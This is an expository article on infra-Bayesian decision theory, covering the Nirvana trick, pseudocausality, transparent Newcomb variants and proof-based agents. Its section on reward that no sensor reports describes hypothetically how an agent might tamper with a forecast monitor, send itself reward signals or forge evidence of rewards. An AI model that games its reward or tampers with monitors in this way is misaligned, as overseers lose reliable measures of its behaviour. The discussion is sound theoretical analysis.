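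An agent that uses the model will two-box when it sees an empty box but has no reason to prefer either choice when it sees a full one. If it happens to settle on one-boxing when the box is full, a real predictor gives it $1,000,000, and otherwise it gets $1,000. The model also ranks always one-boxing below always two-boxing, although always one-boxing earns a thousand times as much.

A larger reward does not help, because the agent has no chance of receiving it. Repeating the game does not help either, because Murphy can leave the box empty in every round. Gelb notes that the agent will come to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

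### Pseudocausality

This problem violates a condition that Appel and Kosoy call *pseudocausality*. The condition requires that if an agent's policy differs from an optimal one only in situations the agent never encounters while following its own policy, then the agent's policy is also optimal.

To make this exact, let C(π) be the set of histories in which every action is the one that π prescribes, whatever the observations are. Let S(π) be the set of histories that have a positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor forecasts π. The problem is pseudocausal if, for every optimal policy π* and every policy π,

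S(π) ⊆ C(π*) implies that π is optimal too.

The condition concerns what happens under the worse policy, π, because Murphy can mislead an agent that follows π* by hard-coding π. The agent then observes what a follower of π would observe, and it can expose the error only if π and π* prescribe different actions at some point in that history.

| Problem | Optimal policy | Worse policy | Where they differ | Chance of this under the worse policy |
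|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one-box | two-box | choosing the boxes | 100% |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | after tails | 50% |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | after the letter | 99% |
| Transparent Newcomb | one-box if full, two-box if empty | always two-box | at a full box | 0% |

The first three problems are pseudocausal, and transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is not.

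Under Gelb's theorem, the lowest loss and the optimal policies carry over from the repeated model to a pseudocausal problem as the agent becomes more patient. Neither carries over in transparent Newcomb, where the lowest loss stays at 0.999 in the model but is 0 in the actual problem, and always two-boxing is optimal only in the model.

### Making a bad situation impossible or a good one possible

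Perfect prediction alone does not cause the failure. Appel distinguishes two kinds of sacrifice that a predictor can reward. An agent may make a bad situation worse so that it never arises, or make a good situation worse so that it can arise. The reward for contradictions handles only the first kind.

Suppose a perfect predictor threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and threatens only agents that it expects to pay. Once threatened, an agent loses more by refusing than by paying, but an agent that refuses never faces the threat. If Murphy hard-codes a forecast that this agent will pay, the threat arrives, and the agent refuses and contradicts the forecast. The refusing agent's worst case is therefore a correct forecast, under which it loses nothing, while an agent that pays loses $1,000.

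The other version of transparent Newcomb, in which the forecast concerns an empty box, works for the same reason. Kosoy explained on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) that a correct predictor can never show an empty box to an agent that would one-box on seeing it. Any forecast that leaves the box empty lets the agent refute it by one-boxing. Gelb's model therefore has the same best policy as the real problem.

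In the version where the full box matters, the agent gives up $1,000 in a good situation to make that situation possible. A wrong forecast keeps the agent out of that situation, so the agent never gets a chance to refute it.

*Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which the driver rescues only an agent that it expects to pay, has the same structure. Surviving is again worth 0.5 with the money and 0.4 without it, and dying is worth 0. With a perfect driver and an infinite reward for contradictions, the values are:

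| | Forecast: pay | Forecast: refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent refuses** | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

If the driver expects the agent to refuse to pay, the agent dies in the desert even if it would have paid. Its worst case is then no better than that of an agent that would refuse, so it has no reason to pay.

A belief function still gives the right answer, because it lists the possibilities for each policy separately. An agent that pays is certain to survive and one that refuses is certain to die, so paying has utility 0.4 and refusing has utility 0. The agent still pays once it reaches the city. The probability of being there is 1 if it pays and 0 if it refuses, so it compares 1 × 0.4 with 0 × 0.5.

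The difficulty comes from converting the belief function into ordinary environments, which respond only to actions. An environment that leaves the agent in the desert will do so whether or not the agent would have paid. Appel regards the hitchhiker as a legitimate decision problem that ordinary environments can't express. Appel still thinks this narrower form is worth having because it gives researchers a much better chance of finding a practical algorithm.

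### A predictor that sometimes errs

Transparent Newcomb becomes pseudocausal if the predictor occasionally fills B by mistake, with probability ε, as in Gelb's noisy version. The loss is now α = 1 − 1,000,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.001 for $1,000,000 and β = 1 − 1,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.999 for $1,000.

The earlier figures for the policy of one-boxing on a full box and two-boxing on an empty one assumed that Murphy mispredicts the policy in every round, but Murphy can choose to mispredict it in any number of rounds. The following formula and figures are a new calculation from Gelb's model.

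Suppose Murphy mispredicts the agent in m of n rounds. In each of those rounds, B is empty with probability 1 − ε, and the agent takes $1,000. With probability ε, B is full, the agent takes it alone, and the contradiction removes the whole run. In the other n − m rounds, the agent gets $1,000,000. The probability that remains at the end is (1 − ε)^m, so the expected loss per round is

(1 − ε)^m × (mβ + (n − m)α) / n

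One more wrong forecast raises the average loss on the remaining histories by (β − α)/n, which shrinks as n grows. It also multiplies the remaining probability by 1 − ε, however long the run is. If ε is 1%, Murphy gains from another wrong forecast only while m is below 99 − n/999.

| Rounds (n) | Wrong forecasts Murphy chooses (m) | Loss from one-boxing if full, two-boxing if empty | Loss from always two-boxing |
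|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Murphy never mispredicts more than 99 rounds. After allowing for the probability that disappears, these wrong forecasts hurt the agent no more than 37 bad rounds would, and this harm matters less in longer runs. In runs of about 98,900 rounds or more, Murphy does best by forecasting correctly every time.

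The agent has to wait longer when the predictor is more accurate. With an error rate of ε, Murphy can make roughly 1/ε wrong forecasts, which is nearly 10,000 when ε is 0.01%. As ε approaches zero, the number of rounds needed grows without limit.

### Exploration and intended actions

A designer can't make a perfect predictor err but can make the agent err, and learning algorithms often explore at random already. In Appel and Kosoy's exploration repair, the agent forms an intention, and a biased coin occasionally reverses it. The hard-coded forecast is about the intention, but the predictor takes the coin into account and fills the box according to the action the agent will actually take.

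Suppose the agent intends to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty, but the hard-coded forecast is that it always intends to two-box.

1. The coin usually leaves the intention alone. The predictor expects two-boxing, leaves B empty, and the agent takes $1,000.
2. Occasionally the coin reverses the intention. The predictor now expects the agent to end up one-boxing on a full box, so it fills B.
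3. The agent sees the full box and intends to take it alone. The coin makes it reach for both boxes, but its intention has already contradicted the forecast, and it reaches Nirvana.

Filan at first doubted that exploration could help, since an agent that two-boxes by accident seems to confirm a forecast of two-boxing. Kosoy replied that the test compares the forecast with the intended action, and that the coin also affects whether the box is full. The repair would fail if the coin didn't affect the box. If the predictor filled B based only on the intention it forecast, a forecast of two-boxing would always leave B empty, whatever the coin showed.

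With a 1% coin and an infinite reward, every wrong forecast that affects the payoffs has some chance of exposure. Each policy's worst case is then its value under a correct forecast (these figures are also a new calculation):

| Intended policy | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
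| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |
| Always two-box | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 |

The agent one-boxes on a full box, which costs it about $10,000 in accidents. It also slightly prefers to intend to one-box on an empty box, because it sees an empty box only when the coin is about to reverse its choice, and the reversal then gets it the $1,000.

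Kosoy thought the need for exploration in learning might justify this repair, but was not sure. It seemed "a little hacky" to Kosoy, with no evident philosophical reason behind it.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Appel and Kosoy's other repair gives the full box an infinitesimal probability when the forecast is two-boxing. This probability, written 0⁺, is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. The repair doesn't require the predictor or the agent to be fallible.

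A *surmeasure* is an ordinary measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labeled "possible". If a history is labeled "possible" but has zero probability under the ordinary measure, its probability is treated as 0⁺. Murphy avoids every surmeasure in which Nirvana is possible, even at 0⁺.

In the first table for transparent Newcomb, this changes two cells. When the forecast was wrong only about the full box, an agent that always one-boxes got $0 and an agent that one-boxes only on a full box got $1,000. Both agents would contradict the forecast if the full box appeared, so both cells become infinite. The worst cases then equal the true payoffs, which are $1,000,000 for each policy that one-boxes on a full box, $1,000 for always two-boxing and $0 for the remaining policy.

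The construction also deals with a problem about limits. Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's error rate is above zero and at most 1%. If the forecast is two-boxing, one-boxing when the box is full has infinite value at every error rate in this range, but the value drops to the small prize when the error rate is exactly zero. Appel and Kosoy's sets of environments contain their limits, so the set also includes the perfect predictor, and the failure returns.

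Appel and Kosoy prevent this with a new distance, under which two measures are at least γ^t apart if a Nirvana history of length t is possible in one and impossible in the other. As the error rate shrinks, the environments now approach one in which Nirvana is still possible with probability 0⁺. With this change, they can translate any of their belief functions, pseudocausal or not, into a set of environments and back.

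Kosoy told Filan that infinitesimals complicate the mathematics a lot. They also require an infinite reward, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is worth nothing. This repair therefore doesn't work with the maximal reward that Appel later came to prefer.

### Degrees of pseudocausality

For the maximal reward, Appel introduced a graded condition called *x-pseudocausality*, where x is a number above 0 and at most 1. Suppose the predictor forecasts a policy σ, the agent follows π, and μ is a distribution over histories that a follower of σ could face. The condition requires that

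(chance under μ that π contradicts the forecast) ≥ x × (distance from μ to the nearest distribution that a correct forecast of π allows)

The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A forecast that changes a lot must therefore leave the agent a good chance of refuting it. If a problem meets the condition, utilities lie between 0 and x, and contradictions earn a reward of 1, then allowing wrong forecasts doesn't change the value of any policy.

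Applying the condition to the standard problems gives these values (the calculation is not Appel's):

| Problem | Largest x |
|---|---|
| Newcomb | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 0.5 |
| XOR blackmail | 0.01 |
| Transparent Newcomb, 1% noise | 0.01 |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | none above 0 |

When x is 0.01, the reward must be 100 times the highest ordinary utility to guarantee accurate values. XOR blackmail has such a low x because an agent that pays has only a 1% chance of contradicting a forecast of refusal. In the earlier calculations, the agent did not need a reward this large to refuse, because choosing correctly in one problem requires less than valuing every policy accurately for every utility function in the range.

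### Whether an agent should solve these problems

No decision theory succeeds in every problem, because someone can always describe a predictor that punishes agents for using that theory. It is therefore reasonable to restrict which problems count as fair. Yudkowsky's criterion is that the outcome may depend on what the agent does but not on the algorithm it uses to decide. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option would do well in a problem designed to reward alphabetical choice, but this doesn't make other agents irrational.

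Perfect transparent Newcomb passes that test if "what the agent does" includes what it would do on seeing a full box. Pseudocausality is stricter. As Kosoy told Filan, it rules out environments that punish the agent for what it would do in "counterfactuals that happen with probability zero".

Kosoy was undecided in that interview about whether this is the right standard, but later leaned towards accepting it because an agent has to be able to learn. When an agent observes something impossible under one of its hypotheses, it has to drop that hypothesis and act on the others. A problem that isn't pseudocausal can require the agent to keep following a plan based on a hypothesis even after observing something impossible under it. Kosoy thinks an agent can be too updateless, and would let it depart from its earlier plans in such cases to keep its ability to learn.

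The critic who had called Nirvana an artificial intervention thought a learning agent should find a way to solve these problems despite the difficulty. The critic also denied that transparent Newcomb was an edge case, and saw it as support for the earlier complaint about Nirvana. Kosoy replied that there is probably an impossibility theorem to be found here, but did not offer one.

Kosoy's argument applies only indirectly to transparent Newcomb. An agent that follows the best policy finds B full in every round, as it should if the predictor is perfect, so it never has to act on a refuted hypothesis. The obstacle comes earlier, when the agent still plans to take both boxes and so always finds B empty. It would see the same thing if B were always empty whatever it planned. It could still discover the difference by trying another policy for a while, at least if the predictor considers only the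 current round, because B would be full as soon as the agent planned to take only B. Kosoy thinks that trying out policies this way misses the point of learning, but in this case an agent can learn the answer by doing so.

The requirement is more convincing as a limit on what one method can learn than as a test of which problems are fair. A designer who already knows how the predictor works can give the agent a belief function, and the agent will one-box. One commenter on the interview saw the failure as a sign that the theory focuses on an environment's statistics and neglects what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy conceded that this was partly true, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn.

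### Physicalist agents

The case for pseudocausality had drawn on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later theory by Kosoy and Appel in which the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside. The agent works out which computations the universe runs and looks for its own source code among them. Kosoy first suggested that pseudocausality was the right fairness condition for these agents too, but soon concluded that it was not. In a straightforward version of repeated transparent Newcomb, a physicalist agent would one-box when it sees that the box is full.

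A physicalist agent compares policies by supposing that its code produces different outputs, but it does not treat every run of its code as its own choice. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the agent takes no responsibility for what its code does when someone runs it on a discontinuous set of memories, or on memories of an action it would not have taken. Without this restriction, the agent could not trust its memory and so could not learn.

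The restriction makes physicalist agents depart from updateless decision theory in more complicated problems. In one of Kosoy's two examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The agent may not randomize, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard the version of itself that pressed B as someone else, whose choice it can't predict or control. If that version might two-box, the opaque box might be empty whatever the agent does, so the agent may take both boxes.

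In the other example, the agent sees a green or red light before it presses a button, and the light is always red. The predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box after green and A, or after green and B. An updateless agent plans to one-box if it ever sees green, which fills the box, and then takes both boxes after the red light it actually sees. A physicalist agent may two-box after either color. If it remembered a green light, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world, including those about the predictor, were wrong.

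## Whether the agent would pursue the contradiction

The Nirvana trick assigns infinite reward to an agent doing something the predictor did not foresee. An agent that expected to collect this reward would neglect its ordinary goals and try to be unpredictable. Appel and Kosoy's agent doesn't behave this way, because the worst-case rule keeps the reward out of every value the agent compares. This protection depends on the model's design, and a designer can remove it by accident.

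### Why the agent normally ignores Nirvana

In Newcomb's problem, the agent values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. Neither value includes anything for the chance that the forecast is wrong. The agent would not pay $1 to make a wrong forecast more likely, because the forecast might still be right, and the agent would then be $1 poorer.

This follows from Appel and Kosoy's *Nirvana-free nonemptiness* condition, which requires every policy to have at least one environment with no chance of Nirvana. They also apply it to policies that leave later choices open.

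Their *extreme point condition* deals with Nirvana that lies in the future. Suppose that in one environment the agent may lose $1,000 in the first round, and reaches Nirvana in the fourth round whatever it does. A plan for three rounds contains no Nirvana, so Murphy can use this environment and the agent guards against the loss. A plan for four rounds has infinite value there, so Murphy avoids the environment and the agent ignores the loss. The agent's first move would then depend on how far ahead it happened to plan. Under the condition, if Nirvana is bound to have some chance of occurring later, the model must treat it as having occurred already. (The exact condition covers only possibilities that can affect a worst-case value and are not mixtures of others.)

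The third safeguard is the clipping step in the update rule, which discards any distribution that assigned Nirvana a nonzero probability on a branch that did not happen. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails, and the agent can now take $1 or $100. In one environment, heads would have led to Nirvana. The constant the agent carries over from heads is infinite in that environment, so both options have infinite value. In another environment, heads would have paid nothing, and the options are worth $0.50 and $50. Clipping removes the first environment, and the agent takes the $100. If the first environment were the only one, clipping would leave the agent with no model at all, so it can't replace Nirvana-free nonemptiness.

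Appel and Kosoy published these three safeguards. The examples below of how they fail are new, apart from the points credited to a source.

### A forecast missing from the list

The usual construction satisfies the first condition because it hard-codes every policy. If the designer leaves one out and it contradicts every remaining forecast, that policy becomes infinitely attractive. The table shows the outcomes when the designer includes only one forecast and the real predictor is perfect.

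| Problem | Only forecast in the model | Agent's choice | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one-box | two-box | $1,000 |
| Newcomb | two-box | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | pay | $4,950 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | refuse | −$10,000 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | −$10,990 |

The agent always picks the policy the designer left out. This choice is correct half the time, but only because the designer happened to omit the better policy in those cases.

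Such omissions are likely in larger problems. For an agent with 20 yes-or-no choices, a designer might save memory by hard-coding only the million most plausible of the 1,048,576 policies. Each of the other 48,576 would then have infinite expected utility if it had any chance of contradicting every forecast on the list. The agent would therefore choose one of the policies the designer thought least plausible.

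A mistake about what counts as a contradiction can make *every* policy infinitely valuable. Suppose the agent's hand slips 1% of the time, and the designer compares the forecast with the action the agent performs. Even an agent that intends to one-box, and is forecast to one-box, now has a value of

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞

The other three combinations of intention and forecast also have infinite expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer one box to two, or a million dollars to a cent. Comparing the forecast with the *intended* action, as in Appel and Kosoy's exploration repair, solves this because the slips then affect the payoffs but can't send the agent to Nirvana.

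### A private coin

Even a complete list of deterministic forecasts does not stop an agent with a private coin, because a toss may contradict any of them. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent one-boxes with probability q. With a reward of R for a contradiction, the agent's expected payoffs are:

- q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × R if the forecast is one-boxing;
- q × R + (1 − q) × $1,000 if the forecast is two-boxing.

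When R is infinite, both quantities are infinite for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so a coin that makes the agent take both boxes once in a million rounds is as good as a fair one.

We can see how the incentive grows by making the reward finite. The last column below gives the agent's average earnings from a predictor that fills the box with the same probability q.

| Reward for a contradiction | Chance of one-boxing | Value the agent expects | Average earnings |
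|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 66.7% | $1,333,000 | $667,000 |
| $10,000,000 | 52.6% | $5,263,000 | $527,000 |
| $100,000,000 | 50.3% | $50,252,000 | $503,000 |

As the reward rises, the agent moves closer to choosing by a fair coin flip, and it expects more from the game while earning less. Nozick's less tolerant predictor would make this worse. It leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize, so an agent flipping a fair coin would earn $500 on average.

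The agent would still have this incentive without the imaginary reward. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives no reward for a contradiction and instead deletes the probability of that history. It allows only deterministic policies, but suppose an agent in its model could toss a private fair coin whenever the counterfactual mugger asked for $100. The mugger asks half the time, and the coin then contradicts the forecast half the time, whichever forecast was made, so each round deletes a quarter of the remaining probability. Murphy does best by always forecasting a refusal. The agent then gets $0 in every surviving history, which counts as a loss of about 0.99, so its expected loss after n rounds is about 0.99 × 0.75ⁿ.

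| Rounds | Worst-case loss from always paying | Worst-case loss from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.557 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.003 |

From the third round on, the model favors the coin. Against a predictor that rewards the agent in proportion to its chance of paying, the coin would earn an average of $2,475 a round, half of what always paying earns. A ceiling on the reward is therefore not enough in repeated games, and the model needs its restriction to deterministic policies. (In Newcomb's problem the coin gains nothing here, because one-boxing already has a loss of zero.)

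### Forecasting the odds

If the agent may randomize, the forecast can specify the probability q that it will take one box. The designer hard-codes a value of q in each environment and grants Nirvana only when the agent chooses a different probability. An agent that chooses 50% in the environment with a forecast of 50% does not contradict the forecast, whether it ends up taking one box or two. Murphy can therefore correctly forecast any q the agent chooses. One-boxing with probability q is then worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

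Aryal and colleagues get a similar result without Nirvana. Their predictor responds to the agent's probability of one-boxing, so the agent can't gain by taking an action it didn't predict.

Forecasting intentions works the same way. The agent settles on an intention deterministically, and any randomness comes afterwards. In either case, the agent must not have another private coin for choosing the odds or the intention. If it does, it can toss that coin to choose between odds of 40% and 60%, and no single forecast of the odds will be certain to match. The forecast has to cover the agent's last choice before any randomness enters.

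### Why infinite expectations tie

Philosophers encountered the same difficulty in Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief offers some chance of an infinite reward, which outweighs any finite loss. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek objected that other strategies also have infinite expected utility, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer belief to them. For example, a person could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads, or do something else that leaves a small chance of believing later.

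*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* uses the same arithmetic to explain why Murphy avoids wrong forecasts in noisy transparent Newcomb. The arithmetic is useful there because Murphy can choose another environment. If every environment offers the agent some chance of Nirvana, good and bad policies get the same value.

Infinite expectations can also make an agent pay money for nothing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a lottery ticket, A, that is worth $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32, $4 with probability 21/128, and so on. Each prize is twice the one before, and from the third prize on, each is three quarters as likely as the one before. The expected value is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite.

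The seller then offers to replace A with ticket B for one cent. If A is worth $1, B is worth $2. Otherwise B is worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. If A is worth $4, for example, B is worth 3/7 × $8 + 4/7 × $2 ≈ $4.57 on average. B looks better for every possible value of A, so the buyer accepts. But by the same reasoning A looks better for every possible value of B, so the buyer pays another cent to switch back and ends up with the original ticket and two cents less.

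An agent that assigns infinite utility to every policy is worse off, because it has no reason to avoid any finite loss. Breaking ties by the probability of Nirvana would not help, because in Newcomb's problem tossing a fair coin gives the highest guaranteed chance of a contradiction, so an agent with this rule would always toss one.

Limiting utility avoids these problems. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* requires a bounded loss function for this reason, citing the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a game with only finite prizes has an infinite expected value. Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to limit utility. They call bans on unbounded utilities and other infinite cases a "craven line of retreat", and they think a reasonable person's utilities may have no upper limit. Their objection has less force against a designer, who must choose a value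 for Nirvana and can make it finite. However, a finite reward does not work for every error rate.

### One bad hypothesis in a prior

Because an infra-Bayesian agent averages across its hypotheses, one faulty hypothesis can spread its infinities to the rest. Suppose the agent is almost certain of the correct model of Newcomb's problem, but gives a probability of one in a million to a model that omits the forecast of two-boxing. Both models value one-boxing at $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth

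0.999999 × $1,000 + 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

The agent takes both boxes because of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false. A finite reward would have to exceed about $999 billion for the agent to do this. If the highest reward were $1,000,000, the hypothesis would add only $1 to the value of taking both boxes.

If the faulty hypothesis gives every policy infinite value, the correct hypothesis has no influence on the agent's choice. Appel has pointed out that an agent can ignore a hypothesis under which it is doomed whatever it does, because that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy. This works only if the amount is finite. Adding 5 to values of 1 and 2 preserves their order, but adding infinity makes them equal.

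Appel and Kosoy remove Nirvana from each hypothesis before mixing. Doing this to the faulty hypothesis leaves an empty set for an agent that two-boxes, which violates Nirvana-free nonemptiness. A designer who checked for this violation would find the fault and have to repair or reject the hypothesis.

Experience is a less reliable remedy. Suppose a hypothesis gives two-boxing a 50% chance of Nirvana in every round. If the hypothesis is already unlikely, Bayes' rule roughly halves its probability each time the agent takes both boxes and nothing happens. After 100 failures, the probability has fallen by a factor of about 10³⁰, but multiplying it by Nirvana's infinite utility still gives infinity. Clipping would discard the hypothesis after the first failure, because it gave Nirvana a chance on a branch that did not occur. Clipping would not discard a hypothesis that predicted Nirvana only from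 the next round onwards.

### Reward that no sensor reports

Wireheading means gaining reward by tampering with the process that reports it. A reinforcement learner might do this by altering the sensor that reports its reward. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* describes the Nirvana trick's infinite value as part of the utility function, which assigns it to worlds where the agent's action differs from what its source code specifies. The agent uses this value when it compares plans, so no sensor has to report it.

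Many reinforcement learners receive a reward after each step, but in the theory that Aryal and colleagues implemented in 2026, utility is a function of the whole history. A designer can assign utility to impossible histories without building anything that detects them. Breaking a camera or a reward counter would not make such a history occur.

Appel and Kosoy formally define Nirvana as a special observation, which a programmer might implement as a real input. The distinction would then disappear. Suppose a monitor stores the forecast in a file, compares it with each action, and sends the agent a very large reward when they differ. The agent could get the reward by changing the file, sending itself the signal, or reading the forecast and doing the opposite.

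Whether a worst-case agent would tamper with the monitor depends on its model. If tampering produces the signal in every admissible environment, tampering has infinite value, and Nirvana-free nonemptiness fails again. If the model also contains an environment in which the monitor resists tampering, Murphy chooses that one, and the agent expects only to lose utility by trying. This protection may not last, because an accidental success could convince the agent that the monitor is vulnerable.

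Rewarding contradictions during training carries a similar risk. An agent repeatedly given a large reward for defying forecasts could learn to defy them, whatever its designer intended the reward to represent. The trick works only if Murphy chooses the forecast in response to the agent's policy. If a training program picked forecasts at random, the agent would learn to defy them for the reward.

Leaving Nirvana out of the sensors doesn't remove the incentive to fake evidence of ordinary rewards. If the agent learns from a bank statement that it has won $1,000,000, and values the statement more than the money, it has the usual reason to forge one.

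### Strangers who stage a misprediction

An outsider might try to exploit the agent by announcing a false forecast. Suppose a stranger says, "I predict that you will keep your money," and holds out a hand for $100. Handing over the money would appear to prove the stranger wrong. If Nirvana depends on the hard-coded policy, the agent's options are:

| | Hard-coded policy: keep | Hard-coded policy: hand over | Worst case |
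|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps the $100** | $0 | ∞ | **$0** |
| **Agent hands it over** | ∞ | −$100 | −$100 |

The agent keeps its money, because the stranger's announcement may differ from the forecast in the model. But if the designer grants Nirvana for contradicting the announcement rather than the forecast, handing over the $100 has infinite utility in both environments. The stranger can then collect the $100 by announcing that the agent will keep it.

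An agent that paid and received nothing would have evidence against its model, but the stranger could answer that the reward comes after one more payment. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar trap. Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each offer is good, so Trump always accepts and spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the ability to make binding commitments can save even a perfectly rational agent from such losses. A commitment to stop after ten payments would limit this agent's loss to $1,000, though a model that assigned no reward to the announcement would avoid the loss entirely.

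### Profiting from pessimism

An agent with no infinities in its model can still sell things too cheaply. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on two slot machines whose chances of paying $1 could change at every step. (The original rewards are in points, which I treat as dollars.) The first machine's chance was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least $0.40 per turn. An outsider who knew that this machine was currently paying 80% of the time could buy the agent's turns for $0.41 each and make an average profit of $0.39.

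The agent still gets more than its guarantee, so this differs from paying two cents to end up with the same lottery ticket. Its caution also protects it from another kind of exploitation. Aryal and colleagues point out that an adversary could make the first machine look generous and then lower its payout once the agent switched. Their agent would not switch, but it would also stay with the second machine if the first really were better.

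In the experiment with a possible trap, the agent's median regret was 39.60 when 99% of worlds were safe. The better machine paid 0.4 more per pull on average, so this regret is equivalent to pulling the worse machine 99 times. An operator who could make an agent treat a trap as possible without building one would keep most of that difference.

People can exploit the same caution by making threats. Suppose a stranger demands $1,000 and threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage otherwise. If a single hypothesis contains both an environment where the threat is real and one where it is a bluff, refusing has a worst case of −$1,000,000 and paying has a worst case of −$1,000, so the agent pays however unlikely the threat is to be real. If the designer instead puts the two environments in separate hypotheses and assigns each a probability, the agent pays only if it thinks the threat has more than a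 0.1% chance of being real.

Kosoy uses this distinction to answer critics who call the theory too pessimistic. The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and other hypotheses in its prior can limit a danger. How easily a stranger's claim of danger can influence the agent therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer expresses as probabilities.

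## Agents that act against proofs about themselves

Most of the designs so far keep the forecast separate from the action, so a designer has to decide what happens when the two differ. Another line of work gives the agent the source code of the whole world, including its own, and has it prove what each action would lead to. In this setup, the predictor is the part of the world that runs the agent's code. The forecast and the action are outputs of the same program and can't differ, so the payoff table for Newcomb's problem has no cells for wrong forecasts.

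The same difficulty arises for any agent that is a deterministic program, because such a program has only one output, so every action it does not take is logically impossible. Even an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has to assign a utility to a history that can't happen.

### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) represents the world as a program U that outputs a utility, and the agent as a program A inside U that outputs an action. For Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to determine whether box B is filled, and again to determine which boxes the agent takes.

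The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form

A = a → U = u

which reads "if the agent takes action a, the utility is u". It then takes the action with the highest proved utility. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs. Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody has to tell this agent where its copies are. A proof about U takes every copy into account, however the world contains them.

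Slepnev's agent also has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops only if the proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves any given statement. No real machine can do this, but the model is meant to define a good choice rather than compute one.

### How a valid proof can cost $5

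The arrow in these statements is weaker than the word "would", because in logic "p → q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "A = $10 → U = $0" and "A = $10 → U = $1,000,000" are both true. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, it also proves both statements. These are *spurious counterfactuals*, meaning that they are provable only because the agent doesn't take the action.

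A spurious counterfactual can also be the reason the agent doesn't take the action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to a higher utility than taking $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the statement

(A = $5 → U = $5) and (A = $10 → U = $0)

The argument uses *Löb's theorem*: if PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P.

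1. Suppose PA proves P. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true because the world pays whatever the agent takes. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and PA can prove this from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

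Every step is valid, so thinking for longer doesn't help. Experience doesn't help either, because an agent that never takes the $10 never sees what it would have received.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their example treats the two actions differently, since only the $5 requires a proof. If an agent instead compares whatever utilities it proves first, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. Searching for short proofs first works here because the genuine proofs are very short. But if a programmer replaces the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the genuine proofs become longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

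According to *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), this kind of argument works only if PA proves that the agent will find a proof of "A = $10 → U = $0", if one exists, before any proof that gives the $10 another utility. Without some such asymmetry, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so its expected utility conditional on taking the $10 is undefined (0/0). In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that considers an action with zero probability under its policy infers that it must be in a different universe. The agent can then keep reasoning, but no longer about its own world. Being unsure of the situation doesn't help much either. Demski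 and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces the $5 and $10 problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

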